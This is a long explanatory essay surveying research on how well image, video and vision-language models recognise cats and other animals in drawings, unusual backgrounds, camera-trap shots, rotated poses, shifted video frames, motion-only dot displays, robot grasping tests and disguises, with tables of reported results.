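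A score of 12% may understate how well the network recognises drawn cats. Its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right one of the five domestic-cat labels, which few people could do from a pencil outline. Even telling cats from dogs can be hard in a simple drawing. *SketchTransfer* (2019) notes that the only clear difference is often the ears, which are pointed on cats and round on dogs.

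Hendrycks and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty with ImageNet-R, where R stands for "renditions". It has 30,000 pictures for 200 of the ImageNet labels, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures and toys. The researchers chose these labels partly so that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake. Paid workers checked the pictures, and graduate students then checked them again.

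A standard ResNet-50 got 7.9% of ordinary photographs with these 200 labels wrong, but 63.9% of the renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues then tried several ways of improving it:

| Network or training | Photographs, % wrong | Renditions, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| About ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
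| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| Photographs repainted in the style of artworks | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| Two methods of distorting the photographs, combined | 8.0 | 53.2 |

Training on ten times as much labelled data hardly helped, presumably because the added pictures showed objects in much the same way as before. Changing how the training pictures looked helped more, but the best network still misclassified more than half of the renditions. Adversarial training lowered accuracy, which is consistent with it protecting a network only on images very close to its training photographs.

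All these figures are averages over many labels, and a network could be better or worse at recognising cats than the averages suggest. ImageNet-R also counts "cat" as the right answer for a stuffed toy cat, so a network scores well by giving toys and animals the same label, whether or not it could tell them apart.

### Sheep in empty fields

A photograph can also be unusual because of where the cat is. In 2018, the researcher and blogger Janelle Shane tested a Microsoft program that captioned pictures. Its captions mentioned sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides, and it tended to label real sheep as cats when they were indoors. The program seemed to have learned which animals go with which places.

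In the same year, Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room for their paper *The Elephant in the Room*. They tested object detectors, which are networks that mark and label the objects they find in a picture. As they moved the elephant around the room, a detector sometimes missed it or gave it the wrong label. Labels on other objects changed too, even though only the elephant had moved. People picked both sets of examples because they were strange, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

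In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how backgrounds affect classification by cutting animals and objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The networks had to choose between nine broad groups, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with cats under "carnivore". An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the background came from another picture of the same group, and to 76.3% when it came from a randomly chosen group.

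The misleading background lowered the score by 6 points, the difference between the last two scores. For other ImageNet-trained networks, the drop was as high as 13.6 points. The larger drop, from 96.2% to 82.3%, probably comes mostly from the cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges. An experimenter who had compared only the original pictures with the randomly pasted ones would have wrongly attributed a drop of about 20 points to the background.

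Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed put 40 to 50% of ordinary pictures in the right group, compared with 11% for random guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made a network assign the picture to the background's group instead of the object's. But most backgrounds did not cause mistakes.

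More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds but less easily misled by them. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds nearly removed the dependence on background, but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some loss is to be expected, since a background is real evidence of what a photograph shows. People use it too, such as when they guess that a blurred shape on a sofa is a cat.

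### Polar bears on grass

Pasted pictures look artificial, so *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) used real photographs. Its test set, CounterAnimal, takes pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, and sorts them by background. The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, lists 7,174 photographs with common backgrounds and 5,926 with uncommon ones, for 45 kinds of animal. A CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

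The same backgrounds had little effect on classifiers trained only on ImageNet. But the comparison favours those classifiers because, as *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* explains, the hard group consists of backgrounds on which CLIP models are likely to fail. If the researchers had looked for backgrounds that confuse ImageNet classifiers, those classifiers might have done worse than CLIP.

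The background may not be the main cause either. A photograph of a polar bear on grass can also differ in distance, angle and season from one of a bear on snow. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds and retested CLIP models. For two of the models, the gap between the two groups stayed at around 10 and 6 points. If the background had caused those gaps, removing it should have closed them.

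In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal (2026) masked parts of pictures to find out which regions a CLIP model's answers depended on. CLIP was right 88.4% of the time on NICO, a set of pictures that show things in varied settings, and its accuracy dropped sharply in only a few cases. One was cars in water, which it sometimes called ships. Those wrong answers depended most on the water and sky, so the background did cause the errors. But Agarwal attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to unusual viewpoints, changes of size and confusion between similar animals.

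Context still seems to matter in general. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as semantic distance (roughly, how unrelated an object is to its surroundings) increases. Its control pictures show the object alone on black, white or random noise, which helps to separate the effect of a misleading background from the effect of losing a helpful one.

### What captioned web images changed

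CLIP improved most on earlier classifiers at recognising drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for a small version of OpenAI's CLIP. It classified 63.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, well below ResNet-50's 76.1%. But it scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69.2% on ImageNet-R, where ResNet-50 had scored only 36.1%. A classifier trained only on ImageNet that is about 68% accurate on photographs would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches.

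CLIP also did better on ImageNetV2. It scored 56.0%, while the linear trend for ImageNet classifiers predicts about 50% for a network with the same accuracy on the original photographs.

Alex Fang and colleagues compared the possible causes in 2022 and found that the choice of training images mattered far more than the captions, the loss function or the number of images. The word "cat" appears in captions of both photographs and drawings, which could help a network connect the two, but captions may have helped mainly by letting researchers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody had labelled by hand.

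Language also causes problems. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was better than simple classifiers at ignoring misleading cues but worse at handling ambiguous labels and writing inside a picture. The paper's examples of ambiguous labels include "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and "Egyptian cat". Given the label "Egyptian cat", the model presumably responds partly to things that look Egyptian, whether or not they are cats.

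### Had CLIP already seen drawn cats?

The web is full of drawings of cats, so CLIP's training data may have included pictures like those in ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of web images and captions that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with copies there, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

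They then removed the similar images and trained CLIP again from scratch. For each test picture, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the cosine between CLIP embeddings. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawn cat had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete every web image above 0.6, which should include most drawings of cats like that one. They also added ImageNet's photographs to CLIP's training set, so that the closest match to each test picture was the same for CLIP as for an ImageNet classifier.

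| Training images | Photographs, % correct | ImageNet-Sketch, % correct | ImageNet-R, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 million | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without 8.3 million similar to the sketches | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

CLIP's score on sketches fell by about 5 points but stayed 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet classifier. Copies and close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

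The deletions still left millions of other drawings in the training set, and some of the same researchers later removed whole styles. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural if they preserved fine texture, as renditions if their textures were flat or simplified, or as ambiguous. They trained networks to make the same distinction and applied them to the whole collection with very strict settings. By this measure, at least 6.4% (around 11 million) of the images that had survived the earlier deletions were renditions.

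The sorting produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because several meant to contain only renditions also included photographs, and vice versa. They then trained the same small version of CLIP on different sets of 57 million images. The scores below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

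| 57 million training images | Photographs, % correct | Renditions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training set, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The mixed set is the most useful comparison because, like the natural set, it excludes ambiguous images such as collages. A random selection from the web contains these images, which might have helped. When CLIP was trained on the mixed set, swapping in 13 million renditions was enough to restore its accuracy on them.

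The loss was about the same for every size of training set the researchers tried, from 4 million images to 57 million. They argue that larger collections of photographs would not remove the loss, though their largest set was still much smaller than the 400 million images that OpenAI used.

### One representation or many appearances?

CLIP may have learned from the drawings in its training data that drawn cats are one more appearance that goes with the word "cat", alongside photographs of tabbies and Siamese cats. Or the variety of styles may have taught it a representation of cats that doesn't depend on style. The difference matters for whether CLIP has the concept of a cat, because a longer list of appearances would still fail on any style missing from the web.

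Removing the renditions made a very large difference, so learning from millions of varied photographs was not enough to make CLIP's representation independent of style. But some of what a model learns from photographs must also apply to drawings, so it learns more than a list of appearances. The model trained on natural images alone still recognised 17.8% of the renditions, far more than it would by guessing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the more photographs a model had learned from, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given score on renditions.

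Neither filtering experiment removed every drawing of a cat while keeping drawings of dogs and other animals. A model that can recognise drawn cats after learning only from photographs of cats and drawings of dogs has separated the animal from the style. The 2023 study left open whether models can do this.

Elias Kempf and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), leaving some kinds of object out of a style during training. They found that training on many styles was essential, and that models recognised the missing objects when their middle layers processed the different styles in similar ways. But models did not do this reliably, and sometimes did worse on the missing objects than if they had never seen the style at all.

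The strongest recent image models classify most renditions correctly. Meta reported in 2025 that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored about 91% on ImageNet-R and 71% on ImageNet-Sketch. Meta trained only an added final layer on labelled ImageNet photographs. The weights this layer learned also worked for most of the drawings, so the network's embeddings of drawn and photographed cats must have a lot in common, which is much closer to a single representation than to a list. However, DINOv3 had learned from about 1.7 billion web images, which surely included drawings, so its scores don't show that a network can learn to recognise drawings from photographs alone.

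People may be able to recognise drawings even without the practice most get from growing up surrounded by pictures. In 1962, the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks published a test of their son, whom they had kept away from pictures almost completely until he was about 19 months old. When they showed him line drawings and photographs of familiar things, he could name most of them. A single child is little evidence, but he seems to have needed no training on drawings. He had learned his words from solid objects that he could handle and see from every side, whereas the networks had learned from still images.

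## Does a network recognise a live, moving cat?

A camera pointed at a live cat produces a series of still pictures, or frames, usually 25 to 30 a second. An image classifier labels each frame without using any of the others. A live cat therefore differs from a photographed one only in the pictures the network receives. People who photograph cats for the web wait until the cat is in good light and near the middle of the picture, and they delete the bad shots. A fixed camera also records the cat when it is partly out of view, washing itself with one leg in the air, or just a grey blur at night.

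Movement carries information that no single frame contains. A person may overlook a cat in long grass until it moves. A classifier that labels frames one at a time cannot use this information, since it would give each frame the same label in any order.

### Photographs without a photographer

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild to photograph animals. Heat or movement triggers the cameras, so no photographer chooses the pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses 57,868 of these pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They show 15 kinds of animal, including domestic cats and bobcats, and come in sequences of up to five, taken about a second apart. In many of them, even people find the animal hard to identify because it is dark, blurred, tiny, half behind a bush, or so close to the lens that only part of its body shows. When biologists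 can't identify an animal in one picture, they look for a clearer one in the same sequence and follow the animal from that picture to the unclear one.

The researchers further trained Inception-v3, a CNN already trained on ImageNet, on 13,553 pictures from ten of the places. They tested it on pictures taken at those ten places on other days, and on pictures from nine places that were not in the further training. In one version of the test the network received the whole picture, and in another it received only the part inside a rectangle that people had drawn around the animal. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

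| | Whole picture, known places | Whole picture, new places | Animal cut out, known places | Animal cut out, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picture on its own | 19.1 | 41.0 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Most confident answer in a sequence | 17.7 | 34.5 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| At least one right answer in a sequence | 14.9 | 28.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |

Bad light and awkward angles can't by themselves explain why the network did so much worse at new places, because the pictures from known places had them too. When the pictures were cropped to the animal, the network got about 8% of those from known places wrong. That is a good result for such pictures, and it shows that a network can evidently learn to handle images that nobody selected.

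The network learned much less about the animals in general. A fixed camera shows the same rocks and bushes in every picture, and each place has its own mix of species. If most of the animals at one camera are coyotes, a rock in the corner of the picture predicts "coyote", but only there. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the surroundings and halved the errors at new places, though it also made the animal larger in the network's input, which helps in itself. Even then, the error rate at new places was more than twice that at known ones. Cameras also differ in angle and lighting, and some use infrared while others use a white flash, so the network may have learned how a coyote looks through particular cameras.

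Training on more pictures from the same places hardly improved the network's accuracy at new places. It correctly identified 80.6% of the cut-out animals there when trained on a quarter of the pictures, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needed about 500 training pictures to reach a certain error rate at known places and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. The trend lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely, so the factor of 20 is rough.

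Performance dropped much less at new places for finding an animal than for naming it. The researchers also trained detectors to draw the rectangle themselves. These scored about 77% on a standard measure at known places and 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each sequence, the detectors scored about 85% at both.

The paper gives no separate accuracy for cats, but in one of its examples the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in three successive pictures, with an average confidence of 82%. A bobcat is much bigger than a domestic cat, but an animal's size is hard to judge from one picture without knowing how far away the animal was.

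Researchers are still working on these problems. *WildIng* (2026) combines the same photographs with others from the Serengeti to study how well a network recognises animals in a different part of the world. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examines whether recognition at individual cameras stays accurate over time.

### Unusual poses

A moving animal is also seen from angles that photographers avoid. Measuring how much the angle matters requires turning an object while keeping everything else the same, which is easiest with computer graphics. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed detailed 3D models of 30 objects that have ImageNet labels on a plain background. Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time when the objects stood upright at a moderate distance, so the graphics themselves caused little trouble.

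The researchers then turned each object at random around all three axes and placed it at a random position and distance. The median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. Turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network recognised was sometimes enough to change the network's classification. Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled ResNet-50, so the problem was not specific to one network. Adding failed poses of these 30 objects to the training pictures did not help much with other objects with the same labels.

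The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of pose, because many of the random positions put the object so far from the camera that it looked very small. Most of the correct answers came from objects that were close. The objects were vehicles and street furniture, such as buses and traffic lights. Photographs almost never show a bus upside down, but people do photograph cats lying on their backs, curled up or hanging off furniture. A network trained on web photographs should therefore have learned more of a cat's poses than a bus's. However, a cat has far more poses to learn, because its body changes shape and a bus's does not.

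People find unusual views harder too, and usually take longer to name an object turned away from its normal position, perhaps because they mentally rotate it back. A classifier that processes each picture in a single pass has no comparable step.

### Right in every frame

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested whether classifiers that recognise an object in one video frame still recognise it a tenth of a second later, as a person who sees a cat does. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds in each direction. The videos came from two collections that both include cats. Four reviewers compared the neighbouring frames with the central one and removed any in which the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably, leaving groups of frames that look nearly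 the same to a person.

A network scores a point for a video only if it labels every frame in the group correctly:

$$\text{accuracy over time} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{b\,\in\,G_i}\;\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(b)=y_i\,]$$

Here G<sub>i</sub> is the group of frames from video i, f(b) is the network's answer for frame b, and y<sub>i</sub> is the correct label. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 1 only if the network gets every frame in the group right.

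This rule is very strict. If a network gets 90% of frames right and its mistakes are independent, it has an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of getting 21 frames in a row right.

| Network and collection | Central frame, % correct | All frames in the group, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs only (ImageNet-Vid) | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 80.8 | 65.7 |
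| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 84.8 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames (YouTube-BB) | 92.9 | 84.7 |

Accuracy falls much less in practice than in the example. If ResNet-152's mistakes on the first collection had been independent, its per-frame accuracy of 84.8% would have given only about 3% under the strict rule, but it scored 70.2%. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain videos. Still, it misclassified a nearly identical frame in at least one in six of the videos whose central frame it got right.

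Training on video frames made ResNet-50 more accurate but did not reduce the 15-point gap on the first collection. Adversarial training reduced it only slightly, and the network trained this way was much less accurate to begin with. Compression faults in the videos were probably not the main cause of the gap. Leaving out one type of compressed frame at a time reduced ResNet-152's gap from 14.6 points to 14.4, 12.2 or 10.2, depending on the type.

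How serious this is depends on how the answers are used. Shankar and colleagues mention a study by Keren Gu and others that used a more lenient measure, based on one neighbouring frame at a time, and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy. An electronic cat flap could use the most common label across several frames, so that a single wrong answer would do no harm. But if it opened as soon as any frame was labelled "cat", a network that mistook 1% of raccoon frames for cats would have about a 19% chance of letting a raccoon in over 21 frames, assuming the errors were independent.

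The study also did not score humans under the same rule. Its reviewers saw the frames in pairs and already knew which label to check. A person naming each frame separately, in random order, would probably also make some inconsistent mistakes, though surely fewer on frames that look alike.

### Moving the picture by one pixel

Changes that nobody would notice may cause some of these mistakes. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. With a normal crop of each photograph, two versions of ResNet-50 changed their answers for 6% and 14% of the photographs. When the researchers shrank the photographs and put them on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%. An animal in a live video is also often small in the frame, though it isn't surrounded by black.

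This is surprising because a CNN uses the same weights at every position, which should make the cat's position irrelevant. It still matters because most CNNs skip some positions to save computation. For example, a unit that detects a cat's eye might respond only when the eye is exactly in the centre of its patch. Along one row of the picture, its responses would be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the next layer keeps only every second position, it receives the 1 only when the eye is at an even position, so moving the cat by one pixel can remove the eye from that layer's input.

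A less precise detector avoids the problem. Suppose the responses around the eye are 0.5, 1, 0.5. The next layer receives 1 when the eye is at an even position, and 0.5 from each side, which also adds up to 1, when it is at an odd position. This is an example of the sampling theorem from signal processing, which defines how smooth a signal must be before one can safely drop some of its values. Modern CNNs drop values repeatedly. In one that Azulay and Weiss tested, the last layer keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts is certain to leave the answer unchanged.

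Training could in principle correct this, since it shows the network many different crops of each photograph. But photographers tend to put the object near the centre and make it fairly large. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore small shifts only for pictures composed this way, which would explain why the shrunken pictures caused more trouble. In their example with a live animal, a very small change in an otter's posture between frames sharply lowered the probability of the correct label.

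Only some of the newer models trained on far more data give steadier answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop within a larger picture, so that one column of pixels left the frame and another entered. They measured how often a model's answer stayed the same after a random shift, and how often it stayed the same after the worst shift of a given size.

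| Model | Random shift of 1 pixel, % unchanged | Worst shift of 1 pixel, % unchanged | Worst shift of 9 pixels, % unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 69.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2 with automatic cropping | 99.5 | 98.7 | 89.9 |

The paper's summary gives a more alarming figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes how the best models represent about 40% of pictures. This figure measures changes in a picture's closest match, not its label. For each picture, the researchers found the most similar of about 1,300 others with the same label, and counted a change if the worst shift led to a different match. Among so many pictures of similar cats, a tiny change in the embedding can alter which one is closest while the label remains "cat".

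In the automatic cropping in the last row, a program scores every possible crop of the picture and passes the highest-scoring one to the network. When the picture moves by one pixel, the winning crop usually moves with it, so the network receives exactly the same pixels as before. The score can come from a random pattern that has nothing to do with animals. This cropping made DINOv2 much steadier and lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points, without changing the network itself. Unstable answers are a real weakness in a system that monitors live animals, but since a score based on a random pattern can remove most of the instability, a steady answer is poor evidence that a network has the concept of a cat.

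### A cat made of dots

People can recognise an animal by its movement alone. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed that a few lights attached to a person look like scattered dots when the person stands still, but like someone walking as soon as the person moves. In *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies* (2011), Pica, Jackson and colleagues showed a walking cat made of dots, along with a pigeon and a human, to 18 Americans and 18 Mundurucu, a people in the Brazilian Amazon who had never seen such animations.

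The viewers had to say whether each figure was facing left or right, with a hundred other dots flickering around it. The Americans were right almost every time and the Mundurucu 98% of the time. When the figures were upside down, accuracy fell to 78% for the Americans and 55% for the Mundurucu, where guessing would give 50%. The skill doesn't seem to depend on growing up with screens. Similarly, the child raised almost without pictures could name line drawings.

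But judging direction is easier than recognising a cat. When the researchers scattered the cat's dots so they no longer formed a body, viewers still got the direction right 82% of the time, probably from the way the feet moved. Naming the species is closer to what a classifier does, and Pica and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people could also do that from the dots.

A harder version fills each frame with random dots, so that no single frame shows an outline. The dots on the animal move with it, while the others move with the background. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) cites a study by Robert and colleagues in which people could tell animals and objects apart in videos like these. Tangemann and colleagues tested a simpler task, finding the moving object, on computers.

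The researchers compared two ways of measuring motion. Optical-flow networks compute features for two successive frames and match them to find where each part of the picture has moved. A motion-energy model treats the video as a solid block with time as its third dimension. A cat walking to the right leaves a slanted track through this block, and the faster it walks, the shallower the slant. Filters tuned to particular slants can measure this motion without information about what is moving. The researchers used a motion-energy model that Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger had published in 1998 to explain the activity of neurons in a part of the brain that processes motion.

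For each of 40 optical-flow networks and for the motion-energy model, they trained a second network to mark the moving object, using 901 realistic computer-generated videos. They then tested it on ordinary videos and on random dots with the same movements. The score is the overlap between the marked region M and the true region T:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|}$$

A perfect answer scores 1. If M covers 60% of the object and nothing outside it, the score is 0.6.

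| Source of motion information | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++, the best on ordinary videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMFlow, the best optical-flow network on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| Motion-energy model | 0.759 | 0.600 |

The network that did best on ordinary videos was nearly useless on the dots. It had presumably learned to match patches by their texture, and random dots have no useful texture. The motion-energy model did worse on ordinary videos but kept most of its score on the dots. In another experiment, the task was to identify a shape visible only through motion, and the motion-energy model was the only one that did as well as human viewers.

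This is similar to the problem with fur. The optical-flow networks were supposed to measure motion, but they relied on appearance because the two always went together in their training videos. The experiment doesn't show that networks are unable to learn from motion, since the motion-energy model is itself a small CNN. It also tested only whether a system could find a moving object, and a system that marked a moving cat perfectly would still have to identify it as a cat.

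### What recent video models do

Vision-language models can now answer questions about videos, and many could probably name a cat in an ordinary one. A single frame is usually enough for this, so success wouldn't show that they use the cat's movement. Videos that show a moving body only as dots are a better test, but the recent studies use human figures.

Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, took 158 recordings of individual people doing things such as dancing, boxing and sweeping a floor, and turned them into moving dots. Six models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had to choose the right action from three options. They scored between about 34% and 41%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the lowest scores can't be distinguished from guessing. Two people who took the same test scored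 93%.

The models were at a serious disadvantage, though, because each got eight consecutive frames of only 128 by 128 pixels, as separate pictures or arranged in a grid. Eight frames cover a small fraction of a dance, and the dots may barely move in that time. The low scores are good evidence that these models could not recognise an action from a few pictures of dots, but weaker evidence about what they could do with a complete video.

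Kadambi and colleagues also cite MotionBench, a test with questions about movements in ordinary videos, such as how often someone repeats an action. Models answered 55 to 58% of the questions correctly and often scored close to chance when a movement was fast or subtle.

*Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) turns videos of people into moving noise or sparse dots, so that the movement remains but no single frame shows a person. It cites Dunnhofer and colleagues, who in the same year compared video networks with recordings from macaque brains. Activity in an object-responsive part of the monkeys' brains carried over from normal videos to motion-only videos, but the networks' activity did so much less.

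No video model had to name a cat in these tests. Cats could be easier to recognise than boxing or sweeping, because a four-legged walk differs from a human one in obvious ways. They could also be harder, because a cat and a small dog differ mainly in how they move when both are shown as dots. The results for human figures make it doubtful that the video models of 2025 could tell the two animals apart.

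### Reaching for a photograph

A cat on a screen and a cat in the room can produce the same pixels in a camera image. An image classifier that labels both "cat" is correct by the standard of its training, in which every example of a cat was a photograph. The difference between the two matters when a machine has to act on the label.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PointVLA* with a two-armed robot that packed laundry detergent from a conveyor belt into a box. They controlled the robot with vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models with an added part that turns pictures and an instruction into movements. They replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. The screen was obviously flat from the side, but to the camera above the belt, the photograph looked much like real detergent.

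OpenVLA and DexVLA, which worked only from flat images, tried to pick up the photograph, but the researchers' own model, PointVLA, did not. PointVLA is DexVLA with the addition of 3D points measured by a depth camera, which showed that nothing was standing on the belt. Because the two models are otherwise so similar, the depth measurements very likely explain the different result. The demonstration used one product in one setting, so it doesn't show how often other pictures would fool such models.

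Depth shows whether something solid is there, but not what it is. A robot with PointVLA's extra input could avoid stroking a photograph of a cat but still try to stroke a stuffed toy.

DexVLA could also get information by touch, which no image classifier can. But it repeatedly reached out, closed its gripper on nothing and tried again. The screen looked the same after each attempt, and the model apparently relied on the visual input.

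## What happens when a cat is disguised, or a person is dressed as a cat?

A network can miss a disguised cat, for example by labelling a cat in a dog costume "dog", or it can label a person in a cat costume "cat". An experimenter has to count these two mistakes separately because reducing one can increase the other. A network that labelled every furry figure "cat" would miss very few cats, but it would also accept nearly every costume, toy and statue as a cat.

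### Missing an animal that doesn't look like one

Many animals are naturally disguised. Most match their background, and some resemble an object that a predator would ignore, such as a twig. For *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022), Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh collected 3,019 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, including felines. The animal was camouflaged in 1,825 of them. They trained one copy of AlexNet on the clear pictures and then on the camouflaged ones, and another copy in the reverse order.

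The copy that finished with camouflaged animals classified 79.6% of new clear pictures and 64.9% of new camouflaged ones correctly. For the other copy, the figures were 84.2% and 62.1%. Both did better on camouflaged animals than a copy trained only on those. Training on camouflaged animals helps, but both copies were still much less accurate on them than on clear pictures. AlexNet dates from 2012, and a newer network would surely score higher. About three quarters of the camouflaged animals matched their background, so many of the mistakes may have come from failing to find the animal, whereas a cat in a dog costume is in full view.

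Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) tells a well-known story of marines fooling a network with disguises. According to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a sensor was trained for a week to identify marines, who then had to approach it unnoticed. One pair somersaulted towards it for 300 yards, and another crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes the book on a marine who stripped a fir tree and walked up disguised as one, with his smile still visible. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* traces the system to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

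This is an anecdote Scharre heard from someone called Phil, not an experiment that counted hits and false alarms, but it is plausible. Training on people who walk upright would not teach a detector that a somersaulting shape is a person. A human guard would have noticed the fir tree walking even if, like the detector, they did not recognise the marine inside it.

### When "cat" is the best available answer

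Whether a network labels look-alikes as cats is harder to test fairly. Suppose an experimenter gives an ImageNet classifier a photograph of a performer in full costume from the musical *Cats*. Only three of the thousand labels are for people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. The list also has "mask" and "fur coat", but nothing for a person dressed as an animal. If the classifier outputs "Egyptian cat", that may only mean that no other label fits the picture better.

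The softmax formula shows how much a label's probability depends on the other labels in the list. Suppose that only two labels get a substantial score, 5 for "Egyptian cat" and 4 for "mask". The cat label then gets a probability of 73%. If the list had also contained "person in a cat costume", with a score of 7, that label would have got 84% and the cat label 11%, even though the picture and the cat score were the same. So if the list lacks the right answer, the network's choice can't show that it has mistaken a performer for a cat.

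With CLIP, an experimenter can add the missing answer as a caption, but the question can still be ambiguous. It could mean "What is shown?" or "What is it really?", and both are reasonable questions. Someone at the theatre who points at an actor in a cat costume and asks "What's that?" may want to hear "a cat", because the costume represents one. ImageNet-R, the test set of paintings, toys and other renditions, uses the first meaning, so the correct label for a stuffed toy cat is "cat".

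*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) used optical illusions to separate questions about how things are from questions about how they appear. In one illusion, two red circles are the same size, but one looks bigger because of the black circles around it. The researchers asked which circle is bigger and, separately, which appears bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the illusions, compared with 62.5% for people.

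They also made fake illusions, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. For the illusions it had previously got right, GPT-4o now answered both questions correctly in 14.3% of cases. Claude 3.5 never did with the same plain instructions, while people always did. The models tended to repeat the answers that fitted the famous illusion, probably because they relied on learned information about it instead of comparing the circles.

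Both models date from 2024, but the same problem could affect a test with costumes. A model may have learned that a catlike figure standing on two legs on a stage is usually a person. To find out whether it has learned more than that, the experimenter also needs pictures of real cats that look like people in costume.

### Toys, statues and drawings

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether CLIP can tell a real object from a look-alike. The researchers collected a dataset called RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), with about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. Its 16 categories include cats, dogs, spiders, cars and houses. They varied material, colour, viewpoint and lighting so that a network could not, for example, pick out every alligator statue by its colour.

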